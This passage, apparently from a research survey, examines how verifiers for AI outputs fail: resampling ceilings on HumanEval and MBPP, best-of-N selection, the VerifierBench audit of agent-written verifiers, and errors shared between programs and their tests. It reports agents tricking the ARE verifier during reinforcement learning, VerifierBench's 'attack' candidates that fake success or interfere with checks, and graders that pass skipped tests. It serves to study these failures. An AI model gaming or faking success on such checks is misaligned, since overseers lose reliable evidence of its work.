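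False acceptances also matter when the proxy rejects every correct candidate, as the checking program without a branch for `None` does. Resampling then discards correct programs until a wrong one passes, so the accepted candidate is always wrong.

### The ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave the first full account of this ceiling. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge whether programs were actually correct. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They measured the share of programs passing the original tests that were correct, which is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts.

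This accuracy rose almost linearly with a model's accuracy on a single attempt. For many models it was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts. In one false acceptance, a program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also converted them to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers.

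Much of the effect came from tasks with weak tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. People wrote the tests, and Stroebl and colleagues excluded tasks on which the original tests rejected a program that passed the larger suite, so their setting has no false rejections. They left model-written tests, which can produce both false acceptances and false rejections, as an open question.

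### When wrong answers carry a cost

If wrong answers carry no penalty, another attempt can't lower the expected number of correct answers. Stroebl and colleagues therefore also scored each correct answer 1 and each unanswered task 0, and subtracted a penalty of up to 8 for each false acceptance. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models tested, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts.

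More attempts become harmful because tasks differ in difficulty. The proxy accepts candidates for easy tasks early, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones, where an accepted candidate is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with two kinds of task. Their values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval are 58% easy tasks, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% hard tasks, with a success rate of 13%. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results for each attempt that a task reaches:

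| Attempt | Task is easy | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Accuracy if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% | 42% |

If a wrong answer is as harmful as a correct one is useful, the third attempt does more harm than good, so the solver should stop after two. If a wrong answer is twice as harmful as that, the solver should stop after one.

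As the number of attempts grew, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose sharply for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Later evidence from mathematics and stronger solvers

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern in mathematics. It grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed an automatic check, and human experts re-examined a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. When the language model Qwen2.5-72B was the judge instead, the figures were only 6.7%, 9.5% and 12.6%. Auditing a proxy with another model could therefore miss most of its false acceptances.

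Yu Wang, Nan Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, looked for solutions that reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. Automatic grading gave higher accuracy than human checking at every number of samples they tried. The gap was largest for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer.

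A stronger solver's mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' claim that weaker models have a higher "false positive rate", because they mostly use the term for the share of accepted programs that are wrong. That share can be lower for a strong model because it writes few wrong programs. For example, if GPT-4o succeeded 90% of the time and Vicuna 10%, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 12% of Vicuna's.

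Adjusting the threshold can help when a verifier gives scores. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on wrong mathematical answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. A fixed test suite with a pass-or-fail verdict has no threshold to adjust.

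### Picking the highest-scoring candidate

The ceiling above applies when a system takes any candidate that the proxy accepts. Many systems instead score N candidates and keep the highest-scoring one. As N grows, the choice depends increasingly on the highest scores. If these mostly go to candidates whose proxy scores are too high, the choice can get worse. MaxPass has this weakness when wrong programs accumulate and the tests stay the same.

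The chosen candidate's true quality declines as the number of candidates, N, grows only if scoring errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Random noise in the scores is not enough. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) analyses a case in which score and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The chosen candidate's expected advantage over the average is ρ times what a perfect scorer would achieve. With N = 100, that advantage is about 2.5 standard deviations for a perfect scorer and about 1.25 for a scorer with ρ = 0.5, and both keep improving as N grows.

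Reddy M and Karmakar produced such a decline in a programming language with only six operations, such as "add 1" and "square". Each of the 60 tasks had a hidden program of four operations, and a candidate's true score was the share of eight input-output pairs it matched. The proxy was a linear model trained on 1,000 labelled programs per task. It scored candidates without running them, using only the program's length and how often single operations and adjacent pairs of operations occurred.

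They define soundness as the true score of the proxy's choice divided by the true score of the best candidate among the same N.

| Candidates (N) | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The first value is always 1.00 because there is only one candidate to choose. Most of the later fall occurs because the best available candidate improves, from a true score of 0.079 to 0.831. The true score of the candidate chosen by the proxy peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.104, still slightly better than a random candidate. The decline after the peak is therefore real, but much smaller than the drop from 1.00 to 0.13 suggests.

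The decline also did not reappear in a larger experiment with about 10 billion possible programs. The simple proxy's true score levelled off, at 0.191 for N = 256 and 0.184 for N = 4,096, a difference that could be chance. A stronger learned proxy's true score kept rising, from 0.056 to 0.357. But soundness fell to 0.32 for the simple proxy and 0.59 for the stronger one, so both wasted much of the extra sampling.

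Reddy M and Karmakar also tested language models that judged MBPP programs without running them. Between N = 2 and N = 32, the soundness of Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.835 to 0.729. The soundness of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.855 to 0.821, but the change was not significant. They left out half of the MBPP problems because each problem's candidates all had the same true score.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer works better on some tasks than on others. Iyengar examined Weaver, which combines several weak verifiers into one score. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, Weaver's top-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver's top-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge call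 per answer.

### Dividing a compute budget

A system with a fixed budget can draw more samples, mix in a second model or check each candidate more carefully. Iyengar's SPLIT method makes this choice using a labelled pilot, usually 32 samples per task on half of the tasks. It estimates the success and error rates, predicts the accuracy of each option, and picks the best. The table shows how many percentage points SPLIT's choice fell below the best choice in hindsight on the other half of the tasks.

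| Setting | SPLIT | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | always use the strongest model: 12.35 |
| CodeContests, real public tests | 0.62 | always use the strongest model: 0.94 |
| MATH-500, language models as judges | 0.06 | one judge call: 0.10; nine calls: 1.69 |
| GPQA, language models as judges | 0.02 | one judge call: 2.58; nine calls: 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified, patches scored by a judge | 0.33 | always accept above 0.5: 2.62 |

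The large loss on MATH occurs because small budgets don't cover even one sample from the strongest model, so the rule submits nothing. On CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, SPLIT's advantage over the same rule was not statistically significant.

Mixing models has limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing them would have added about 5 points if their failures had been independent, but it added only 1.6.

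Extra judge calls can also fail to help. On MATH-500, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. Wrong acceptances grew proportionally more, so the ratio TPR/FPR fell. On GPQA, nine calls reduced wrong acceptances and added 4.8 points at 64 samples per question.

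Bae shows that when a budget is divided among tasks, giving the hardest tasks the most attempts can be wasteful. If a task has success rate p and has already been assigned k attempts, one more adds p(1 − p)^k to the expected number of solved tasks. After nine attempts, this is about 0.039 for a task with a success rate of 10% and 0.001 for one with a success rate of 0.1%. On the hardest set of tasks, using a related model's past results to direct the attempts raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. The calculation of expected gains assumes a nearly perfect verifier.

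### What average error rates hide

Applying the formula to average rates can overestimate or underestimate accuracy. Suppose half of the tasks have a success rate of 39% and half have 1%, with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.05 on every task. The formula gives an accuracy of 78% for the average success rate of 20%. With unlimited attempts, the actual accuracy is 90% on the easier half and 12% on the harder half, or 51% overall.

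Now suppose every task has a success rate of 20%, but the FPR is zero on nine tasks out of ten and 0.5 on the tenth. The average FPR is again 0.05. The actual accuracy is 100% on the nine tasks and 26% on the tenth, or 93% overall. A user who knew only the average FPR would underestimate accuracy on the nine tasks and greatly overestimate it on the tenth.

In practice, error rates vary from task to task. On CodeContests, Iyengar found that the public tests had a false positive rate of zero for most tasks and a high one for a few. On GPQA, the judges' true and false positive rates both varied with the difficulty of the question. A version of SPLIT that used average rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine judge calls at 64 samples, about twice the real gain of 4.8. A version that used each pilot question's own rates predicted 4.6.

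Even the more detailed version assumes that candidates for the same task are independent and that the pilot's tasks and models resemble those the system will be used with later. It also needs labelled candidates, which a builder that sees only the task text does not have.

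## Audits of model-written verifiers against labelled candidates

VerifierBench, which Yin and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how often verifiers written by agents are wrong. It has 222 tasks and 4,993 labelled candidates. For each task, an agent with no more information than a solver writes one program that returns PASS or FAIL. The agent may test drafts on candidates it makes up. The program is then frozen and run on the labelled candidates, which are hidden from the agent.

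### How VerifierBench scores a verifier

The tasks come from six existing benchmarks. In 95 tool-call tasks, the solver has to call the right functions with the right arguments. In 80 state tasks, it has to change something in a simulated environment, such as an order in a shop's database. In 47 code tasks, it has to write a patch for a Python project.

| Candidates | Correct verdict | Number | Contents |
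|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | PASS | 222 | one designated solution per task |
| Valid variants | PASS | 1,344 | 840 with cosmetic changes, 504 that reach the goal by another route |
| Ordinary errors | FAIL | 2,629 | unfinished or slightly wrong work, or work that breaks something else |
| Attacks | FAIL | 798 | attempts to exploit a gap in the checks, fake success or interfere with the verifier |

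The labels come from the way Yin and colleagues constructed each candidate, and the benchmarks' own graders provide a second opinion. Both can be wrong, so every task had to pass six checks:

1. The original grader gives every candidate the verdict that its label predicts.
2. It gives the same verdict when it runs again from the same starting state.
3. Every recorded verdict can be traced to an exact candidate and version of the grader.
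4. No two candidates that look identical to a verifier have opposite labels.
5. The candidates expose three trivial verifiers, which accept everything, reject everything, or accept only the reference solution.
6. When one check in the grader is removed or altered, the verdict on at least one candidate changes. Yin and colleagues tried 1,410 such alterations.

The score is the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus 100, with both rates in percent and averaged over tasks (Youden's index times 100). Crashes and timeouts count as wrong answers for both rates, so a score can be negative.

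### More false rejections than false acceptances

Yin and colleagues tested 19 models in Pi, a harness (software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools). Scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1. The table shows the four best models and the two worst.

| Model | True positive rate | True negative rate | Score | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 | 13.5% |
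| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 14.2 | 4.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 | 3.7% |

Every model was worse at accepting correct candidates than at rejecting incorrect ones. True positive rates ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and true negative rates from 79.2% to 96.3%. Crashes explain only part of the difference, because 57.1% to 100% of the correct candidates that did not pass, depending on the model, received an explicit FAIL.

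The difference comes mostly from state and code tasks.

| Task type | Mean true positive rate | Mean true negative rate | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call | 79.2% | 85.8% | 85.2 (GPT-5.6-sol) |
| State | 27.7% | 85.2% | 34.6 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Code | 40.2% | 90.6% | 76.9 (Kimi K3) |

On tool-call tasks, verifiers from eight of the 19 models had a higher true positive rate than true negative rate. On state tasks, no model's verifiers accepted even half of the correct candidates.

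A task to change the location in a user's profile shows both kinds of error. GPT-5.6-sol's verifier tried to read the profile text as structured data, failed, and rejected all six correct candidates. Claude Opus 4.8's verifier accepted all six, but also 12 of the 18 incorrect ones, because it did not properly check that the name and email address were unchanged. Kimi K3's verifier checked those fields, accepted all six correct candidates and rejected 16 of the incorrect ones.

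### Verifiers that reject everything

Most false rejections came from all-reject verifiers, which reject every candidate for their task. In the records of nine models, these verifiers produced 87.9% to 96.0% of all false rejections. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a separate batch of verifiers that GPT-6-astra wrote in two harnesses at low and high reasoning effort. In each of the four conditions, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything, and these produced 93.3% to 95.5% of the false rejections.

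The average true positive rate is a misleading description of a typical verifier. In Pi at low effort the average was 64.0%, but 123 verifiers accepted every correct candidate, 76 accepted none, and only 23 were in between. Excluding the 75 verifiers that rejected every candidate, the published averages imply that the other 147 accepted about 97% of correct candidates and rejected about 92% of incorrect ones. The same calculation gives about 97% and 89% to 90% in the other three conditions. GPT-6-astra's remaining verifiers were more likely to accept an incorrect candidate than to reject a correct one.

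All-reject verifiers also make a model look better at resisting attacks. In the same condition, GPT-6-astra's verifiers accepted 7.3% of attacks overall, but the 147 that accepted anything accepted 11.0%. On code tasks, GPT-5.1's verifiers accepted no attacks, but they accepted no correct patches either. Verifiers from 17 of the 19 models accepted 0.0% of attacks on code tasks, where those models' scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9.

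In repeated sampling, an all-reject verifier lowers the average true positive rate and the average false acceptance rate by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same (12.8 in this condition). Accepted candidates are as likely to be correct as before, but on a third of the tasks the solver never gets a candidate accepted, no matter how many attempts it makes. This looks the same as a task that is too hard for the solver. Running the verifier on a single candidate known to be correct would distinguish the two cases.

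### The effects of harness and reasoning effort

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, which was 12.2 points higher than in Pi and the best of the 36 combinations of model and harness. Google's harness raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score by 15.0 points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 9.2, and OpenAI's Codex lowered the scores of four GPT models by 4.1 to 26.6 points. The harnesses also used different prompts and reasoning settings, so the differences can't be attributed to the harness alone. In the surviving records, for example, Opus had extended thinking on in Claude Code, while Pi runs that recorded a setting had it off. With only one generation per task, some of the differences may also be chance.

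One state task requires the solver to exchange a pair of earbuds ordered by mistake. In Claude Code, Opus carried out the exchange in the environment and stored the result for comparison. In Pi, it wrote down the steps it expected to work and relied on replaying them later, though it had not run them successfully. The Claude Code verifier accepted all nine correct candidates, while the Pi verifier accepted none. Both rejected all eight incorrect candidates.

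More reasoning effort hardly changed GPT-6-astra's overall score, which rose by 0.5 points in Pi and fell by 1.3 in Claude Code. Results improved on code tasks (by 3.8 and 1.4 points) and got worse on state tasks (by 5.4 and 3.6). On tool-call tasks in Pi, the high-effort verifiers accepted 63 more correct candidates, but they also accepted 128 incorrect ones that the low-effort verifiers had rejected. They rejected only three incorrect candidates that the low-effort verifiers had accepted.

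Agents could run code in the environment only 20 times per task, which may explain part of the decline on state tasks. In Pi, 4 of the 127 runs on state and code tasks reached this limit at low effort, and 77 did at high effort. On 30 of the 32 tasks from τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, the high-effort agent reached the limit before it wrote the first version of its verifier.

### Conditions that the task never set

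Yin and colleagues read the code of selected verifiers to find out why they rejected correct work. In 16 verifiers for 12 tasks, they found conditions that nothing in the instruction, the tool descriptions or the environment's rules required. They call these "unjustified checks".

In one banking task, the solver has to submit a card application and record why a customer wanted to close an account. GPT-6-astra's verifier used a list of permitted tools to catch unrelated changes to the customer's data. The list left out a query that only reads the customer's past disputes, although the task allowed it. All nine correct candidates used the query, and the verifier rejected them without running anything.

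Another task involves an order with three office items: a keyboard, headphones and an office chair. The verifier identified office items using a keyword list that included "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine correct candidates.

In a code task from Django, a Python web framework, the verifier rejected any patch that changed a file named `__init__.py`. The rule was meant to stop solvers from tampering with the tests, but ordinary source files can also have this name. All four correct patches changed such a file, so the verifier rejected them. GPT-6-astra's verifiers from the other three conditions didn't have this rule, and they accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten incorrect ones. The rule therefore gave no extra protection on these candidates.

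Other verifiers accepted only one way of writing a value, such as device identifiers containing only digits. A verifier by Qwen3.7 Plus had a similar fault in a DNA analysis task. The tool's description gave "insertion" as the default mutation type, but the verifier treated a missing type as an empty string, so it rejected four of the nine correct candidates.

Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures they had already seen, mostly by GPT-6-astra. The cases show how a verifier can go wrong but not how often each fault occurs. The explanations come from reading the code, and nobody tested them by removing the faulty conditions to see whether the correct candidates would then pass.

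### Why self-tests missed the faults

In eight of the 16 verifiers, the agents' own tests used only solutions that the faulty condition already allowed. Yin and colleagues call this "confirmatory self-testing". The agent in the Django task, for example, fixed several technical problems until its verifier passed a good patch and failed a bad one. But the good patch changed `query.py`, so it didn't test the ban on `__init__.py`. More good patches to the same file would not have revealed the fault. Bad patches would not have helped either, because a verifier can reject a bad patch for the wrong reason and still appear to work.

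The other eight verifiers never accepted a complete solution during development. Their agents tried to test one, said in their final messages that this testing was incomplete, and submitted the verifiers anyway. These eight verifiers rejected all 72 correct candidates.

A successful self-test can therefore be weak evidence of a verifier's quality. GPT-5.6-sol wrote two verifiers for a booking cancellation task, one in Codex and one in Pi. Each candidate came both as structured data and as the original text of the function calls. The Codex verifier required the text to be valid JSON, although the task did not, and it rejected all seven correct candidates. Its self-tests had succeeded because the good example contained only the structured data. The Pi verifier accepted all seven, although its self-test could not run because a system command was missing.

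Yin and colleagues suggest that an agent trace each condition in its verifier back to something in the task and test it with solutions that differ in ways the task permits. They also suggest that the agent save part of its budget for testing the final version. They did not test whether either suggestion helps.

### Specifications for single functions and whole projects

In *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write another kind of check, executable specifications, and found similar faults. Each specification has a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which a correct result must satisfy. If the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, for example, the postcondition can check that the returned positions differ and that the numbers at those positions add up to the target. The benchmark has 2,494 programming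 puzzles and 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

A specification counted as right only if it accepted every valid test and rejected every invalid one. GPT-5-mini did best on the puzzles, getting 47.0% right, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best on the software issues, getting 20.2% right. In each cell of the next table, the first number is for accepting valid tests and the second is for rejecting invalid ones. The "every test" columns give the share of specifications that judged all tests of that kind correctly, and the "average" columns give the average share of tests judged correctly.

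| Model | Puzzles, every test | Puzzles, average | Issues, every test | Issues, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 / 52.8 | 94.8 / 94.3 | 30.8 / 53.0 | 58.1 / 53.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0 / 59.7 | 88.5 / 95.5 | 19.6 / 45.8 | 45.0 / 46.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.0 / 46.0 | 94.9 / 91.8 | 37.4 / 57.2 | 67.9 / 57.9 |

The averages don't support as clear a contrast as Chen, Dai and colleagues draw from the "every test" figures, which they take to show that specifications are too loose for puzzles and too strict for software projects. On puzzles, GPT-5-mini's specifications judged invalid tests correctly more often than valid ones. On software issues, Claude's specifications did better on valid tests than on invalid ones. A specification for a software issue also had many more chances to fail by being too strict, because it had to accept about 123 valid tests but reject only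 about three invalid ones.

Many model-written specifications for software issues contained conditions that the task never set. One listed the types a function could return but left out ordinary decimal numbers, which were valid. Another called `len` on its input, which fails for some ways of storing a matrix. Conditions that were too strict or depended on internal details or one representation of the data accounted for 34.7% of Claude's failures. Another 33.4% came from missing imports or undefined names. The models also saw the relevant repository code, and experiments on shared errors have found that seeing faulty code can bias a check.

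Flawed specifications still helped choose between programs. When Qwen3-8B wrote specifications for puzzles without extended reasoning, fewer than 6% were entirely right. But when the researchers used them to rank ten programs per puzzle, the top program was correct 62.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a random choice. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.9%.

### Builders that start with a known answer

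If a builder has an example of correct work, it can at least check whether its verifier rejects everything. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks that required writing static-analysis checkers, programs that search source code for a type of defect without running it. For each task, the agents received the patch for a real security flaw and two examples, the code before and after the patch. A good checker raises an alarm on the old version that disappears in the new one.

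Across 21 combinations of model and harness, the agents produced a checker that told the two versions apart in 73.65% of runs, but only 32.30% of runs met all the requirements. The best combination reached 45.33%. The other requirements included capturing the actual defect, not tailoring the checker to the patch, and keeping false alarms in the rest of the project to at most 25% of a sample. A false alarm is a false rejection of sound code.

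Part of the difference comes from the standard set for the agent's working process, rather than from accuracy. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the OpenCode harness, dropping the requirements for process and normal completion raises the success rate from 39.67% to 48.67%. In the same condition, 90.67% of its checkers told the two versions apart, so many checkers that were right about both known examples were still inadequate. He and colleagues attribute 15.96% of the failed runs they analysed to too many false alarms and 25.32% to running out of budget. They used Claude Opus 5 to judge the alarms and the quality of the checkers, so the standard depends partly on a model's judgements, though these agreed well with people's.

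Running the checker during development seems to help a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate was 39.67% when it could see the results of running its checkers and 13.33% when it could not. Without those results, only 41.67% of its checkers told the two versions apart. Other conditions also differed between these runs, so the missing feedback may not explain the whole drop.

#### Verifiers for mathematical counterexamples

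Model-written verifiers did much better in an audit reported in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took undergraduate theorems and removed one assumption from each, which usually makes the statement false. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote a verifier for each new statement to check whether a proposed counterexample satisfies the remaining assumptions and contradicts the conclusion.

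One of the researchers then examined 177 answers by versions of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model trained on this task. The verifiers had accepted 101 answers, of which 99 were valid counterexamples, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. Precision was 98%, but with a sample this size the true error rate among accepted answers could be as high as 7%.

Zouak and colleagues traced none of the four errors to a faulty verifier. Their explanation is convincing for the two false rejections. In one case, the model had followed an unclear description of the expected format. In the other, the statement was still true without the removed assumption, and the model had correctly answered that no counterexample existed. The two false acceptances are harder to explain this way, because a sound verifier should have rejected both answers. One did not contradict the conclusion, and the other contained a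 badly constructed mathematical object.

The verifiers in this audit had also been strictly selected. Gemini wrote 12,376 verifiers, and Zouak and colleagues kept 4,707. The audited answers came from a test set based on just 2,389 of these, each of which had accepted a counterexample proposed by Gemini itself, so a verifier that rejected everything could not have reached the audit. The audit doesn't cover the verifiers for about two thirds of the problems used for reinforcement learning, which had no such confirmed counterexample.

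The task is also easier to check than most agent work because a theorem states its conditions explicitly, while an instruction to a customer service agent leaves many permitted actions unstated. The solver received a short description of the format the verifier expected, which prevents many of the disputes about how answers are represented seen in VerifierBench.

#### A judge with and without reference actions

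*ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) compared two ways of checking an agent's work on a simulated phone with apps for messages, email and calendars. In the first, a language model read all of the agent's actions and a list of criteria, then gave a verdict. The second was a verifier that matched each human-written reference action to one of the agent's actions and checked the order and timing. It required exact matches for details such as which email the agent had replied to, and used a language model to compare free text. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B, and people had labelled all 450 test runs.

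| | Agreement with people | Precision | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Verifier with reference actions | 98% | 99% | 95% |

These figures imply that the judge was too lenient, accepting about a third of the failed runs, whereas the programs written by most VerifierBench models mainly rejected correct work. The agent-written tests in OpenSkill were also too lenient.

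The second method also split the verdict into many small steps, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the reference actions. It does show that a model that judges whole runs poorly can be reliable when it only has to compare one message with another. A model building its own evaluator has no such reference.

Even the better verifier had weaknesses its developers had not foreseen. They had tested it on altered versions of the reference actions, but note that such tests catch only expected problems. During reinforcement learning, agents found ways to trick it, and the developers added another check on the agents' messages.

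### Faults in the official graders

Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and removed 45 of them, or 17%, because the benchmarks' own graders were faulty. The removed tasks included all 37 from Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line. In 35 of these, the grader counted skipped tests as passed. In another, it counted a browser crash as proof that a security filter had worked, and in the last, it gave different results for the same candidate.

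Three more of the removed tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. Their grader misread some of the test output and gave full marks to an empty report, so a patch that did nothing could pass. In the last five tasks, from a benchmark of function calls, the answer key conflicted with the rules on leaving out default values. Earlier studies had found that SWE-bench's official tests cover too little, so Chen, Dai and colleagues used an extended set for CodeSpecBench.

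The 222 remaining tasks passed all six checks, but Yin and colleagues point out that a grader and a label can agree and both be wrong. Sometimes the right verdict is unclear from the task itself. In another Django task, all four of GPT-6-astra's verifiers rejected the correct patches because an old internal function was no longer available. Yin and colleagues could not determine whether the patch had to keep that function, so they excluded the case from their count of unjustified checks.

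Graders written by people can also contain conditions that the task doesn't state. The verifier in *ARE* assumes that each task has only one correct set of changes. If the reference solution sends a message through one app and the agent uses another, the agent fails. This assumption works only if the task says clearly which app to use.

A hidden grader is also a proxy for what the task's author wanted, so its faults distort any audit that treats its verdicts as the truth. If a model-written verifier correctly failed a Terminal-Bench solution because the tests were skipped, but the original grader passed it, the audit would count the verifier's verdict as a false rejection.

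## Experiments on errors shared by a solution and its checks

The B4 model assumes that a program's correctness is independent of its tests' correctness. In VerifierBench, however, many self-tests shared an error with the verifier because they repeated an assumption already built into it.

One way a solution and its tests can share an error is that the model copies it from the solution into the tests. Suppose a shop charges 5 euros for shipping but ships orders of 50 euros or more free. A model writes a program that ships free only above 50 euros. When it reads this program to write tests, it treats the program's behaviour as intended and writes a test that expects a 5 euro charge on a 50 euro order, although the right charge is 0.

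A solution and its test can also share an error because the model misreads the task the same way both times. A task asks for the number of days from one date to another, counting both dates, so 1 March to 3 March should give 3. The model overlooks "counting both" and writes a program that returns 2. In a new session, without seeing the program, it overlooks the same words and writes a test that expects 2.

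Hiding the program from the model that writes the tests prevents copying, but it can't prevent a repeated misreading.

### Tests written after a faulty program

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect of copying with five models on HumanEval+, MBPP and the full BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks). Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers discarded the correct programs. They also discarded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, because those faults would be too easy to find. For each task, they kept the remaining program that failed the fewest tests.

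The models then wrote test suites. A suite counted as detecting a fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution. Suites written from the task description alone, in a new session, detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for suites written after the faulty program.

The table shows how many percentage points lower detection was than with the description alone when the model had access to the faulty program.

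| Model | Program in the prompt | Summary first | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Program earlier in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
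| Average stated in the paper | 13.2 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 11.7 |

With "summary first", the model summarised the program before testing it. With chain-of-thought, it first reasoned about the expected behaviour, and with chain-of-verification, it answered questions meant to expose mistakes in its draft tests. The last column imitates an ordinary coding session, in which a user asks for a program and then for tests. All the differences are statistically significant. In the chain-of-thought and conversation columns, the average of the five models' figures is one point higher than the stated average, so each column may contain a misprint.

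None of the prompting methods removed the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults. When models could already see the program, adding the task description raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference was not significant for any model.

The problem seems to be the tests' expected values. Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test used an input on which the faulty and correct programs behaved differently, whatever value the test expected. Suites written from the description alone often did worst on this measure, although they detected the most faults. A model that reads the program can therefore be better at finding an input that exposes a fault, but give the wrong expected output for it. The number of tests and the share of code lines they ran did not explain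 the differences in fault detection.

Weaker task descriptions did not reverse the result on MBPP. Three degraded versions of each description all led to detection rates 10.6 to 14.0 points higher than the original description with the program.

Even so, the model detected only 25% of the faults when it worked in an independent context. The rate would probably have been higher if the researchers had not chosen hard-to-find faults. The published figures also don't separate faults the model missed because it misread the task again from faults its inputs never exposed.

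### Correct code, faulty code and a model's own code

All the programs in that experiment were faulty, so it could not show whether reading a correct program helps. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had compared correct and incorrect programs, using 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, on tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. When the prompt contained the task description and a correct program, 73.9% of the tests the models wrote were correct, compared with 47.1% when the program was incorrect. With the description alone, about 72% were correct, so adding a correct program helped little, while adding an incorrect one lowered the share of correct tests by about 25 percentage points.

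The effect on detecting faults was smaller. Averaged over the three datasets, the models detected the fault in the incorrect program on 69% of tasks when they saw only the description, 42% when they saw only the program, and 63% when they saw both. These older models apparently made good use of the description even when the program was visible. The faults were also easier to detect, since Huang and colleagues picked incorrect programs at random.

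Most of the wrong tests had wrong expected outputs. On HumanEval, when GPT-4 was given the description and an incorrect program, 97.9% of its wrong tests had this error. When it was given only the incorrect program, 48.6% of its wrong tests had invalid inputs instead.

Huang and colleagues found that models relied less, on average, on their own programs than on programs from elsewhere. Replacing a correct program with an incorrect one lowered test accuracy by 8.5 points when the model had written the code, and by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere. The results varied so much between models that this difference is weak evidence. On HumanEval, for example, GPT-4's own incorrect code lowered its accuracy by 16.1 points, while incorrect code from elsewhere did not lower it at all.

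#### Real bugs in Java projects

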